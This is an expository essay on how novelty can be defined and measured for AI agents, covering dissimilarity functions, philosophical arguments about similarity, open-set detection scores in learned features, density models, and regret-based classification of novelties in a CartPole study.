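People do not always treat difference as the reverse of similarity. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. Most people in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, with 67 percent choosing them as more similar and 70 percent as more different. His explanation is that people attend more to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference, and the two Germanys were familiar enough to have many shared and many distinctive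 features. Ratings of similarity and difference usually mirror each other closely, but an evaluator who wants to base a dissimilarity function on human judgement should ask people about differences directly.

### How a change of units reverses a verdict

Even where a metric is acceptable, someone has to choose which one to use. The obvious candidate is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the record holds a single CartPole world with a 1-metre pole and a 1-kilogram cart. One new world has a 1.3-metre pole and the same cart, and another has the same pole and a 1.6-kilogram cart.

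| Units | Distance of the longer pole | Distance of the heavier cart | Threshold | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metres and kilograms | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | heavier cart only |
| centimetres and kilograms | 30 | 0.6 | 10 | longer pole only |

Both rows describe the same worlds. Changing the threshold cannot fix the second row, because any threshold low enough to make the heavier cart novel also makes the longer pole novel.

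A common remedy is to divide each variable by its usual spread, which cancels the units. This is impossible for a variable that has never varied, because its spread is zero, yet such variables may be the ones an evaluator most wants to watch. In ordinary episodes of CartPole, for example, gravity is always 9.8, and the pole's length and the cart's mass are also constant.

Boult and Scheirer note that Euclidean distance has a problem with units and ignores how much each variable affects the outcome. It also counts two runs of an unchanged world as different if the pole starts at a different angle in each. Their own CartPole measure compares what would happen next. It avoids these problems and is asymmetric.

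### More experience, less novelty

As long as the function and the threshold stay fixed, adding a state to the record can lower the smallest dissimilarity or leave it alone, but cannot raise it. In symbols, if the record *E* is part of a larger record *E*′, then

min over *E*′ of D(*u*, *v*) ≤ min over *E* of D(*u*, *v*)

Everything that is novel relative to the larger record was therefore already novel relative to the smaller one. Experience can only remove novelty.

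This means the rule does not depend on how often or how long ago something happened. If one raccoon came to the dog flap eight years ago and ten thousand dogs have come since, a similar raccoon today is not novel. That is correct if the evaluator wants to know whether such a thing has ever happened, but less useful for judging whether it is unusual. To judge that, the evaluator would have to include frequencies in the world state, which the framework permits.

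The framework also allows the dissimilarity function to depend on the record, but then the guarantee no longer holds. Let dissimilarity be the difference between two animals' weights divided by the standard deviation of all the weights in the record, and let the threshold be 1. If the record contains two animals, weighing 1 and 9 kilograms, the standard deviation is 4. A visitor weighing 12 kilograms differs from its nearest match by 3 kilograms, so its dissimilarity is 0.75 and it is not novel. If eight more animals of 9 kilograms are added to the record, the standard deviation falls to 2.4. The same visitor's dissimilarity rises to 1.25, which makes it novel, even though the added animals weigh the same as one already in the record.

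Tversky's experiments suggest that human judgement also depends on the surrounding cases, which a fixed function cannot reproduce. He asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 percent and Hungary rose to 60 percent. Some of this change could have come from people choosing Norway instead of Sweden, but the effect persisted in a version where people ranked all the choices. Tversky argues that the third country changes how people group the others, which makes different features prominent.

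### New combinations of familiar parts

Suppose a robot has met a red cube and a blue ball, and then meets a red ball. The dissimilarity between two objects is the number of attributes, out of colour and shape, in which they differ. A green cube serves as a comparison case.

| New object | Differences from the red cube | Differences from the blue ball | Smallest | Attributes found nowhere in the record |
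|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| green cube | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 1, neither object is novel, and the rule misses the new combination. With a threshold of 0.5, both are novel. No threshold separates the red ball, which combines a familiar colour with a familiar shape, from the green cube, which has a colour the robot has never seen.

The two right-hand columns of the table differ in when the minimum is taken. The nearest-experience rule adds up the differences for each past object, then takes the smallest total. The last column instead takes the smallest difference for each attribute separately, then adds those differences. Subtracting the last column from the smallest total gives 1 for the red ball and 0 for the green cube, so the gap measures only how new the combination of attributes is. The framework lets the function use the whole record, so an evaluator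 could include this gap in it, but the definitions don't require it.

Whether a robot should count its first red ball as novel depends on its task. If its job is to put red things on the left and balls on the right, the red ball is the first object for which its two rules conflict. If its job is to pick up anything under a kilogram, the combination of color and shape doesn't matter.

### The argument that similarity is empty

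These choices raise the question of whether there is a single right dissimilarity function, one that measures how different two things are overall. Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that no such measure exists. If things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, because Goodman showed that the count is the same for every pair of things.

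His argument treats membership of any class as a property, however arbitrary the class. In a universe of a dog, a raccoon and a lorry, the dog and the raccoon share two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. The dog and the lorry also share two classes. With *n* things, a class that contains a given pair may include or exclude each of the other *n* − 2, so every pair shares exactly 2^(*n*−2) classes. With ten things, every pair shares 256.

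Satosi Watanabe, a physicist and information theorist, reached a similar result in 1969 by counting predicates instead of classes. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it would make a duckling and a swan as similar as two different swans. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets the argument out in three premises:

1. The number of predicates true of both of two distinguishable things is a constant, as is the number true of only one of them.
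2. Every predicate corresponds to a property.
3. The degree of similarity depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they do not.

It follows that any two distinguishable things are similar to the same degree.

The first premise is the theorem. The predicates "white" and "swims" allow four complete descriptions of a bird, such as "white and does not swim". Combining the predicates with "and", "or" and "not" produces one predicate for every set of these descriptions, or sixteen in total. Each bird satisfies eight of them. Two birds with different descriptions share four, and each satisfies four that the other does not, so they share a third of the twelve that apply to at least one of them. This proportion is the same for every such pair, and Blumson shows that it does not change for any larger finite number of descriptions.

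Which predicates are simple depends on which ones we start with, so counting only simple predicates, such as "white" and "swims", does not settle which birds are novel. Let "matched" be true of birds that are white and swim and of birds that do neither. Someone who starts with "white" and "matched" can define "swims" as true of birds that are both or neither. Now suppose the record contains only a swan, which is white and swims, and a bird is novel if it differs from the swan in more than one respect. A crow that is not white and does not swim differs in two respects in the first vocabulary, so it is novel. In the second it differs in only one, because both birds are matched, so it is not novel, even though only the description has changed, as in the centimetres example.

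In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped his ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's "grue", an invented predicate that applies to things examined before some date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. He attributed both cases to logic and language.

Biologists met a practical version of the problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when the school of numerical taxonomy tried to classify organisms by algorithm, without prior theory. The blog post *Similarity* (2010) describes how different choices of variables gave different groups. Bacteriologists also tended to set the cut-off at 70 percent similarity, and other biologists at 90, 95 or even 99.

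### Replies to the argument

The theorem is sound in the finite case, so philosophers have mostly attacked the other premises. One group rejects the second, arguing that only some predicates pick out real properties. Blumson argues that restricting the predicates often still leaves every pair of things equally similar. If predicates that nothing satisfies are excluded, the proportion of shared predicates remains a third. If only complete descriptions count, it is zero, because two different birds never share one.

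He finds the same trouble in David Armstrong's influential account, which allows "red and round" as a property of a red ball but allows no properties formed with "or". "Red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and round", so if "red" and "red and round" are two different properties, "red" counts as formed with "or" and is forbidden. Armstrong's rules then leave each thing with only one property, and any two different things have nothing in common.

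Blumson would rather change the third premise and give properties different weights. "Red and round" should weigh at least as much as "red", which should weigh at least as much as "red or round". This blocks the conclusion, but he leaves open whether the weights reflect how natural a property is or how important it is to someone.

Goodman had called importance "a highly volatile matter". At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. He also imagined three glasses, two filled with colourless liquid and one with bright red. The colourless pair look most alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person who learns this would group the red glass with the glass of plain water.

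In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argue that similarity is flexible but not arbitrary, because comparison itself helps determine which respects are relevant, in ways psychologists can study. In one experiment they describe, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar in the context of pets than when no context was given. This is a good reply for psychology, which has to explain the comparisons people actually make, but it is less help to an evaluator who has to decide which comparison a machine ought to make.

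### What the task can settle

In the framework, each dissimilarity function belongs to a task, and the task determines which respects of comparison count or, in Blumson's terms, what weights they get. The function is therefore not meant to measure overall difference. A robot that serves drinks needs a function that separates water from acid, but a robot that arranges glasses by colour does not.

This accepts most of what Goodman said. He also objected that once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Calling two things similar in being red just means that both are red. In the same way, once an evaluator has chosen the variables, the weights and the threshold, "novel" means only that no past state is close enough on those variables. This is acceptable for a framework of definitions, since the framework already leaves those choices to each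 evaluator.

Boult and Scheirer concede that it is hard to choose in advance what matters to a task, and they advise care because "novel world states may have an unpredictable impact on it". Suppose the drinks robot's evaluator has only ever dealt with water and records the colour and volume of each drink. Acid of the usual colour and volume then has a dissimilarity of zero, while harmless dyed water may count as novel. Under the formal framework, chemical composition would have belonged in the world state all along because it is relevant to the task, but nobody had a reason to include it before the acid arrived.

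A dissimilarity measure that includes every variable can hide a change that matters. Suppose an evaluator adds 100 irrelevant variables, and ordinary states typically differ by 0.1 in each. The Euclidean distance between two ordinary states is then typically 1. A change of 0.5 in the one variable that matters raises this distance only to about 1.12, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variation.

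Choosing a dissimilarity function is easier in a planned test, where the evaluator introduces the novelty and knows which variable will change. Outside such tests, the evaluator may learn which variables mattered only after something has gone wrong. If the evaluator chooses the function at that point, the verdict is nearly worthless as evidence, because a suitable function could make almost any troublesome liquid count as novel. Fixing the function beforehand avoids this problem, but the function may then leave out the variable that turns out to matter.

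## Measuring dissimilarity in learned representations

In CartPole, an evaluator can compare two worlds by their pole lengths, because the world state includes them. A photograph contains only pixel values, which are a poor basis for comparison because most of them change if a dog takes two steps to the left. Researchers therefore usually pass each image through a neural network already trained on some task and compare the lists of numbers it computes shortly before its final output. These numbers are called learned features, and the part of the network that produces them is called an encoder. An evaluator who builds D_obs this way has to choose an encoder and a score to compute from its output.

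### One example, several scores

Suppose an encoder reduces every image to two features. The record holds two dogs, at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and two frogs, at (0, 8) and (6, 8). A new image A is encoded at (3, 0), halfway between the dogs, and a new image B at (6, 1), right next to the second dog.

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest class mean. The mean of the dogs is (3, 0), so A scores 0 and B scores about 3.2. With a threshold of 2, only B is novel. The distance to the nearest sample gives the opposite result, since A is 3 away from either dog and B is 1 away from the second. The framework uses this second score, the smallest dissimilarity to anything in the record. A class mean takes less storage, but it may lie at a point to which no image has been mapped.

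The Mahalanobis distance is a common refinement of the first score. It rescales the features using their variances and covariances within the known classes, which removes the effect of their units. Like any method that divides by spread, it fails in this example because the second feature never varies within a class, so its spread is zero.

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, proposed a score that gives every stored sample its own reach, depending on how close the other classes are. As *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) describes the method, it takes a training sample, measures the distances to samples of other classes and halves them. It then fits a curve to the shortest of these halved distances. The curve is a Weibull distribution, which comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small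 values. The result is a probability that a new point belongs with the sample, and it decays with distance:

probability = e^(−(distance / scale)^shape)

The probability for a class is the highest value among its samples, and an input is "unknown" if every class's probability falls below a threshold. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) sets the threshold so that 95 percent of the known inputs in a validation set pass.

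In the example, each dog is 8 and 10 away from the two frogs, so the halved distances are 4 and 5. Two values are too few for a real fit, so let the scale be 4, the shorter halved distance, and the shape be 2. Image A then has a probability of 0.57 and B has 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, both are familiar. Adding a third frog at (3, 4), 5 away from each dog, shrinks the scale to 2.5 and lowers A's probability to 0.24.

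| Score | Image A, at (3, 0) | Image B, at (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| distance to nearest class mean | 0 | 3.2 |
| distance to nearest sample | 3 | 1 |
| Extreme Value Machine, two frogs | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Extreme Value Machine, three frogs | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| error of a simple generative model | 0 | 1 |

Image A has become novel because the record has grown. The Extreme Value Machine fits the framework if the dissimilarity is 1 minus the probability, but this dissimilarity depends on the rest of the record, so the guarantee that experience can only remove novelty does not apply. The change may be justified, since a frog so close to the dogs is evidence that the boundary of "dog" is nearer than it seemed. But only known classes provide such evidence. If the nearest frog were 100 away, each dog's reach would be about 50 in every direction, and a raccoon 10 away would be classified as a dog.

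Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, instead use the largest distances within a class. Their method, OpenMax, measures how far each correctly classified training image is from its class mean, then fits a Weibull distribution to the twenty largest distances in each class. A new image is suspicious if it is far from the mean even compared with the class's most unusual members. Image A would be the most typical dog possible by this measure, because it lies exactly on the mean.

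### Prediction error

The last row of the table comes from a generative model, which produces an expected observation to compare with the actual one. Suppose the model has learned from the first four samples that the second feature is always 0 or 8, and predicts whichever is closer. Image A matches the prediction exactly, and B is off by 1.

In *Metacognitive Mechanisms for Novelty Processing*, Burachas, Grigsby and colleagues incorporate such a score into the framework. Their SAIL-ON-funded research draws on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on the errors. Instead of checking whether a dissimilarity exceeds a threshold, they call an observation surprising if the agent's model, given its current estimate of the state, assigns it too low a probability. Larger errors are therefore tolerated when the prediction is less certain. If a CartPole agent predicts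 a pole angle of 2 degrees and observes 3.5, the error is three standard deviations when the model's standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, but only one when it is 1.5.

This rule uses past states only through what the model learned from them, so it never compares the present state with individual past ones. This helps it detect new combinations of familiar parts. A robot that has seen a red cube and a blue ball may have learned to predict shape from colour, in which case its first red ball will produce a prediction error.

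Large errors can come from novelty, but also from a wrong estimate of the current state or a model that has not finished learning. Burachas and colleagues therefore propose two further quantities, which measure how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the state and about the model's parameters. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Random flicker on a screen is hard to predict frame by frame, but after a while no frame changes what the agent believes about the screen, so these quantities stay low. They have not yet tested the proposal in experiments, since they left working agents to future research.

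### The theorem about linear transformations

All these scores operate on features, while the guarantees about open space risk, the share of the labelled region that lies far from known data, may concern the original space. Bendale and Boult addressed this in their paper on open world recognition. Let *T* be a linear map from *n* dimensions to *m*. Let *O* be the original open space, and let *O*′ be the set of points to which *T* maps it. Their theorem covers classifiers that threshold a score that decays with distance in the transformed space:

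if the risk measured with *O*′ is at most δ, the risk measured with *O* is less than εδ, for some constant ε

If *T* keeps all the dimensions, this is easy to prove. A linear map multiplies every volume by the same factor, which cancels because the risk is a ratio of volumes. If *T* drops *n* − *m* dimensions, a labelled region in the feature space corresponds to a region in the original space that extends through all the dropped dimensions to the edge of the large ball *S*. If the ball has radius *R*, the proof bounds the volume of the region's open part by a multiple of δ(2*R*)^(*n*−*m*). For a radius of 10, (2*R*)^(*n*−*m*) is 8,000 when *T* drops three dimensions and about ten trillion when it drops ten. The risk is a share and cannot exceed 1, so a bound of this size does not limit it. Bendale and Boult say that their bounds are generally not tight, but they warn that a small non-zero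 risk among the features may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

A risk of zero stays zero under the theorem. This seems to be the useful case, but the definition of *O*′ makes zero risk almost impossible to reach once *T* drops a dimension. In the example of the two dogs, with small balls of radius 1 and a large ball of radius 10 centred on (3, 0), if *T* keeps only the first feature, the dogs are at 0 and 6 on a line. A classifier that labels everything within 1 of either as "dog" appears to have no open space risk. In the original plane, however, it labels two vertical strips that run from one edge of the large ball to the other. About 92 percent of their area is open space, and they contain both of the original frogs.

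Technically, this example does not refute the theorem. The point (0, 5) is in open space and *T* maps it to 0, so *O*′ includes even the positions of the dogs, and the classifier's risk measured with *O*′ was never zero. But the theorem's guarantee does not apply when open space is measured in the natural way, by distance from the transformed samples.

Deep networks are also nonlinear, so they can stretch one region and squeeze another. Volumes then no longer change by a common factor, even if no dimension is lost. In their paper on deep networks, Bendale and Boult therefore prove only that OpenMax manages open space risk "as measured in the AV feature space". The AV, or activation vector, is the list of class scores before the final softmax.

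Adversarial images are a good argument for measuring dissimilarity between activation vectors rather than between pixels. With nearly invisible changes to its pixels, someone can turn a picture of a hammerhead shark into one that a network labels "scuba diver". The altered picture is still very close to the original in pixel space. In the space of activation vectors, it lies far from real scuba divers because its scores for related classes don't match theirs, so OpenMax rejects it. But measuring dissimilarity there makes the guarantee depend on an encoder that nobody designed to measure novelty. Bendale and Boult themselves expected that an unknown kind of shark might land too close to the known ones for OpenMax to reject it.

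### What the encoder throws away

A network trained on a red cube and a blue ball to tell red things from blue things can do so by colour alone, so training need not preserve shape. If its features record only colour, a red ball has the same features as the red cube. Every score in the table depends only on an image's features, so the two objects get identical scores, and no threshold or better distance measure can separate them. As with the raccoon that shared a dog's features, whether this novelty is imperceptible or ignored depends on where the boundary between the perceptual operator and the agent is drawn.

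Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it classified 95 percent of test images correctly, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a random novel image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved 0.537.

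To find out how much of the error comes from such overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. A real detector would not have the novel images in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not cleanly separate ImageNet's thousand classes from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on these features. This claim is too strong, because their classifier was linear, and a curved boundary might separate some images that a flat one could not. But the result is a fair estimate of how well simple scores can do.

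Li and colleagues found a second source of error when the features of familiar and novel images differ in only a few directions. Measuring distance over all directions then obscures the difference, as in the earlier example with 100 irrelevant variables. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on familiar and novel images together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions depended on the type of novelty. Those that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting images of textures and of wild plants and animals.

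In a planned test, the evaluator knows what the novelty will be and can legitimately choose to measure dissimilarity along the directions in which it shows up. An agent has to choose those directions before it knows what the novelty will be. A dissimilarity function that works well for an oracle may therefore be useless for designing a detector, even when both have the same encoder.

### The familiarity hypothesis

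According to the familiarity hypothesis, novelty scores from deep networks often work because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An image classifier computes a score for each class by adding up weighted features. Suppose the score for "dog" adds 1 each for fur, floppy ears and a snout. A dog in full view scores 3, and a lorry scores 0. Treating a low score as a sign of novelty correctly flags the lorry, even though no feature has detected its wheels. In trained networks, images from unfamiliar classes tend to produce fewer strong activations than images from familiar ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

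The hypothesis also predicts specific mistakes. If a bush hides the dog's ears and snout, the score falls to 1, and the dog may count as novel. If a beetle of an unknown species sits next to a dog in full view, the score remains 3, and the beetle goes unnoticed.

In terms of Tversky's formula, such a detector counts the features that only the old image has and gives no weight to those that only the new one has. This is nearly the reverse of the asymmetric function in the previous section, which gave new features the most weight. An evaluator can easily write down the asymmetric function, but a network can compute it only if it has features for things absent from its training.

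*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) starts from this hypothesis and argues that detectors limited to familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose new features the encoder does not capture. It therefore looks for "unexplained observations", the parts of the input that familiar features do not account for. In the picture above, a dog's features would explain the dog but not the beetle. Including unexplained observations reduced the number of missed anomalies.

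Novel classes that closely resemble known ones are also hard to detect, because few familiar features are missing. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to mistake such classes for known ones with high confidence. Its tests arrange classes in a hierarchy and vary the number of steps between the unknown and known classes, which reveals when a score that works well on distant classes fails on close ones.

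### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Another way to avoid choosing a distance is to estimate how the familiar data are distributed and call an input novel if its density under that estimate is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this method can fail even if the estimate is exactly right, because density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data.

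Take one feature, *x*, between 0 and 1, with density 2*x*. The density is 0.2 at 0.1 and 1.8 at 0.9, so the first point is the more novel. Now record *x*⁴ instead of *x*. This loses no information, since anyone can take the fourth root. But the fourth power squeezes small values together, and density rises where points move closer. The rule is

new density = old density / rate at which the new coordinate changes

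The new density is 50 at the first point and about 0.6 at the second. The second point is now the more novel of the two, although only the representation of the data has changed.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter almost any ranking of points by density. For any strictly positive density on a convex space, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some continuous, reversible change of coordinates makes the density of every point equal its score. The change needs to alter only one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, another such change can swap the densities of any two interior points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

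They also built an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones and even fewer of a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a tiny region of colour space and the black ones a region a thousand times as large, so the two groups are meant to have the same density. (The published proportion of white pixels, 1001⁻³, is a slip. It should be 1/1001 to make the densities equal.) Density scoring then flags the dark grey pixels, which are hard to notice, and ignores the white ones, which are obvious to a viewer.

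The probability threshold of Burachas and colleagues has the same weakness whenever observations are continuous. Le Lan and Dinh recommend a ratio of two densities, one for familiar data and one for a background of possible anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. However, this method requires guessing in advance how anomalies are distributed.

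One could reply that features should matter, since an evaluator chooses them to decide which similarities and differences count. Le Lan and Dinh would largely agree, as they object to people using whatever coordinates the camera or the network provides and leaving the choice unstated. An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the choice can affect the result. If half of all images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, a model of how frequent each breed is makes the typical dog 100 times less probable than the typical cat. Only a model of the two species, which makes them equally probable, is useful for a task that concerns species.

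A better generative model can be a worse novelty detector. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, by adding noise to images and measuring its error in reconstructing them. It detected photographs of wildlife reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it often reconstructed accurately although it had never trained on them. A low prediction error can therefore mean that the model generalizes well rather than that the input resembles its training data.

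### Larger encoders and samples of the unknown

The strongest argument for feature distances is that better features should make them more reliable. Li and colleagues confirm that larger networks and more varied training data usually help. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed, then counted how many novel images, taken from ImageNet-OOD, also passed. With ResNet-50, an ordinary network trained only on ImageNet, the best of four scores based on the network's confidence let through 77 percent of the novel images. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger network trained on internet-scale data, the best score still let through 45 percent.

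Distances improved too, but Li and colleagues attribute more than 5 percentage points of AUROC error to features that do not separate familiar from novel images, even with the largest encoder. The best available score was also still well below that of their classifier with advance knowledge. Choosing the most useful directions for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of this gap, so the large encoder often contained the relevant information but the distance did not use it.

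Researchers who use distances can also train the encoder to separate known classes from unknown ones. In *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024) include samples of unknown classes in the training data and push their representations away from those of the known classes. They then label an input unknown if its representation lies close enough to the mean of the sample unknowns. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with animals as known classes and vehicles as unknown, this reached an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.748 for an ordinary classifier that used its highest class score. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied classes, the figures were 0.724 and 0.629.

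However, Brignac and Mahalanobis took their training samples from half of the unknown classes in each dataset, so the encoder had already been trained on things much like those it had to detect. Li and colleagues tested how well such training generalizes. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Training on samples of the unknown works when the evaluator can guess roughly what will come. SAIL-ON separated the designers of agents from the designers of novelties to prevent such guessing.

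The same difficulty is harder to see with large encoders. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some networks use for pretraining. Li and colleagues found that these networks detect ImageNet-OOD images much better than other networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet. Under the framework, the interpretation of this result depends on when the record of experience begins. If the record includes pretraining, the ImageNet-OOD classes were never novel to these networks. If it begins later, the score partly reflects experience that the record leaves out. For an encoder trained on much of the internet, an evaluator may have no practical way to check what that experience included.

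## Regret and whether a novelty matters to the task

A dissimilarity function measures how much has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. A raccoon and a lorry may differ equally from everything in the record, but only the raccoon can get through a dog flap. Boult and colleagues' framework therefore adds regret, the loss an agent incurs beyond that of the best available action. An evaluator assigns regret after the agent has acted, because nobody can know the risk of an unknown state in advance.

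### World, observation and agent regret

Which action was best depends on how much one knows, so the framework has three regret functions:

- World regret takes the true world state and the action. It compares the action with the best one for someone who knows the true state, so only an oracle can compute it.
- Observation regret takes the observation and the action. It compares the action with the best one for someone who has only the observation. An agent can approximate it, especially if it learns the right answer afterwards.
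- Agent regret also takes the observation and the action, but it concerns one particular agent. Boult and colleagues give no formula for it. They remark that a poor agent may have more agent regret than observation regret, which an evaluator should define by reference to an oracle or to the best agent with the same data.

Suppose letting a raccoon into the kitchen carries a loss of 10 and shutting out a dog carries a loss of 1. Of the animals that look like dogs on the flap's camera, one in a hundred is a raccoon. For such an animal, the expected loss is 0.1 for opening and 0.99 for staying shut, so opening is the best action given the picture. If the animal is a raccoon, opening has a world regret of 10 but an observation regret of zero.

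An agent that later learns about the raccoon may compute a regret of 10 and treat its decision as a mistake. Boult and colleagues warn that an agent's own estimate of regret is only an approximation, because the best decision with limited data can still turn out badly, and the agent may then find regret where there should be none. If it then stays shut for every animal that looks like this one, its average loss rises from 0.1 to 0.99.

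### Managed and nuisance novelty

A managed novelty is a world novelty under which the agent's regret stays below a set tolerance. A nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret disagree significantly. The second name is misleading because "nuisance" usually means something irrelevant that gets in the way, like a stain on a handwritten page. In the framework, a change that is irrelevant to the task is not a nuisance novelty, because both regrets are zero and therefore agree.

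The flap opens in all four cases below, and a picture of a raccoon nearly always shows a real one.

| Visitor | World regret | Observation regret | Framework's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| first raccoon, looks like a raccoon | 10 | about 10 | neither |
| first raccoon, looks like a dog | 10 | 0 | nuisance |
| dog in a raccoon costume | 0 | about 10 | nuisance |
| dog with an unfamiliar beetle on its collar | 0 | 0 | managed |

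Most people would call the beetle the nuisance, but it is the only managed novelty in the table.

Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid nuisance novelties or to account for them in their metrics. If the raccoon looks exactly like a dog, a test based on world regret penalizes the flap for making the best decision its camera allows. If the dog wears a costume, the same test rewards it for a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

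How a test is scored can also create a nuisance novelty. The hidden second cart in CartPole affects neither world regret nor observation regret, so a change to it is a managed imperceptible novelty. If detecting the change also earns points, world regret depends on detection but observation regret does not, and Boult and colleagues class the same change as an imperceptible nuisance.

The published table of novelty types, which divides the eight combinations by high and low regret, differs from these definitions and does not use agent regret. In the table, a novelty is managed if world regret and observation regret are both within their tolerances, and a nuisance if only one is.

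The table and the prose definition can disagree. Suppose the pushes in CartPole become stronger, and the best agent keeps the pole up but a clumsier one drops it. If an evaluator computes the table's regrets for the best agent, the novelty is managed. Under the prose definition, it is not managed for the clumsier agent, whose regret is high. When both tolerances are 0.5, the table also counts regrets of 0.49 and 0.51 as a nuisance, although they hardly differ, but not regrets of 1 and 10, because both exceed the tolerances. The table also has managed and nuisance entries in rows without world novelty, while the prose definition of "managed" applies only to world novelties.

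The prose definition is better for judging a particular agent, but the table's version is more useful for planning a test because an evaluator can apply it with a reference agent before the agents under test have acted.

### The CartPole study

Boult and colleagues used CartPole to examine how dissimilarity relates to performance. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It must keep the cart within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. In the normal world, the cart has a mass of 1, the pole has a length of 1 and a mass of 0.1 per unit length, and each time step lasts 0.02 seconds. Every run starts with the four observed values set randomly between −0.05 and 0.05.

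The agent simulates both pushes one step ahead and picks the one that leaves the pole closer to upright. It compares the results using the pole's angle, with a weight of 1, and its angular velocity, with a weight of 0.005, and ignores the cart's position and velocity. The agent never learns, so it keeps simulating the original world even after the world changes.

Their measure of how far a new world differs from an old one has four steps:

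1. Run an agent that is optimal in the old world in the new world, and record the states it observes.
2. At each of these states, take the push that would be best in the old world.
3. Compute the next observation twice, once with the old world's physics and once with the new world's.
4. Square the difference between the two results, and average over all the states and random starts.

The result is the prediction error of an agent that is optimal in the old world and acts in the new one.

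If we ignore the pole, a push of 10 on a cart of mass 1 changes its velocity by 0.2 in one time step. If pushes in the new world have a strength of 15, the change is 0.3, so the prediction is off by 0.1. If pushes instead stay at 10 but a constant force of 5 also acts on the cart to the right, a push to the right changes the velocity by 0.3 and a push to the left changes it by only 0.1. The prediction is off by 0.1 in both cases, so the squared error is 0.01 in both worlds. Including the pole does not make the errors differ, because the pole also responds in proportion to the total force. The two changes therefore have nearly the same dissimilarity.

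In the experiments, dissimilarity grew with the size of the change in push strength or sideways force. But reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push strength did not lower the agent's average reward (1 minus its average loss), even though its simulations used the wrong values. Changing push strength lowered the reward only at the extremes, where pushes were too weak to counter gravity or so strong that one push sent the pole past its limit. A sideways force lowered the reward, and a larger force lowered it more.

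The agent's decision rule explains the tolerance that surprised Boult and colleagues. Suppose that without a push the pole would lean 2 units to the right at the next step, and that each push moves it 5 units left or right. The agent compares a lean of 3 units to the left with a lean of 7 to the right, and chooses the push that gives the smaller lean. If it wrongly assumes that a push moves the pole 8 units, it compares 6 with 10 and chooses the same push. The assumed strength makes no difference because the two pushes are equal and opposite. Stronger gravity pulls the pole further in the direction it already leans, so it rarely changes the choice either.

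A sideways force can change which push is better. If the force moves the pole 3 units to the left, the pole would lean 1 unit to the left without a push, so the other push becomes better. An agent that does not know about the force picks the same push as before.

Dissimilarity therefore does not determine regret. An extra 5 units of push strength and a sideways force of 5 are about equally dissimilar to the normal world, but only the sideways force harms an agent that ignores it, so no threshold on dissimilarity could reliably separate the two. Boult and colleagues class the change in push strength as managed, and as either unanimous or ignored depending on whether the agent flags it. The change is harmless partly because the agent cannot choose how hard to push. If it could, it would need to know how strong its pushes were.

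### Problems with the regret formula

For CartPole, Boult and colleagues define the regret of an action as

regret = loss of the action taken − loss of the best action given the same observation

The loss is 1 if the pole or the cart passes its limit at the next step, and 0 otherwise. World regret and observation regret are equal in this version because nothing hidden interacts with the cart or the pole. They could differ if an invisible pendulum sometimes hit the pole.

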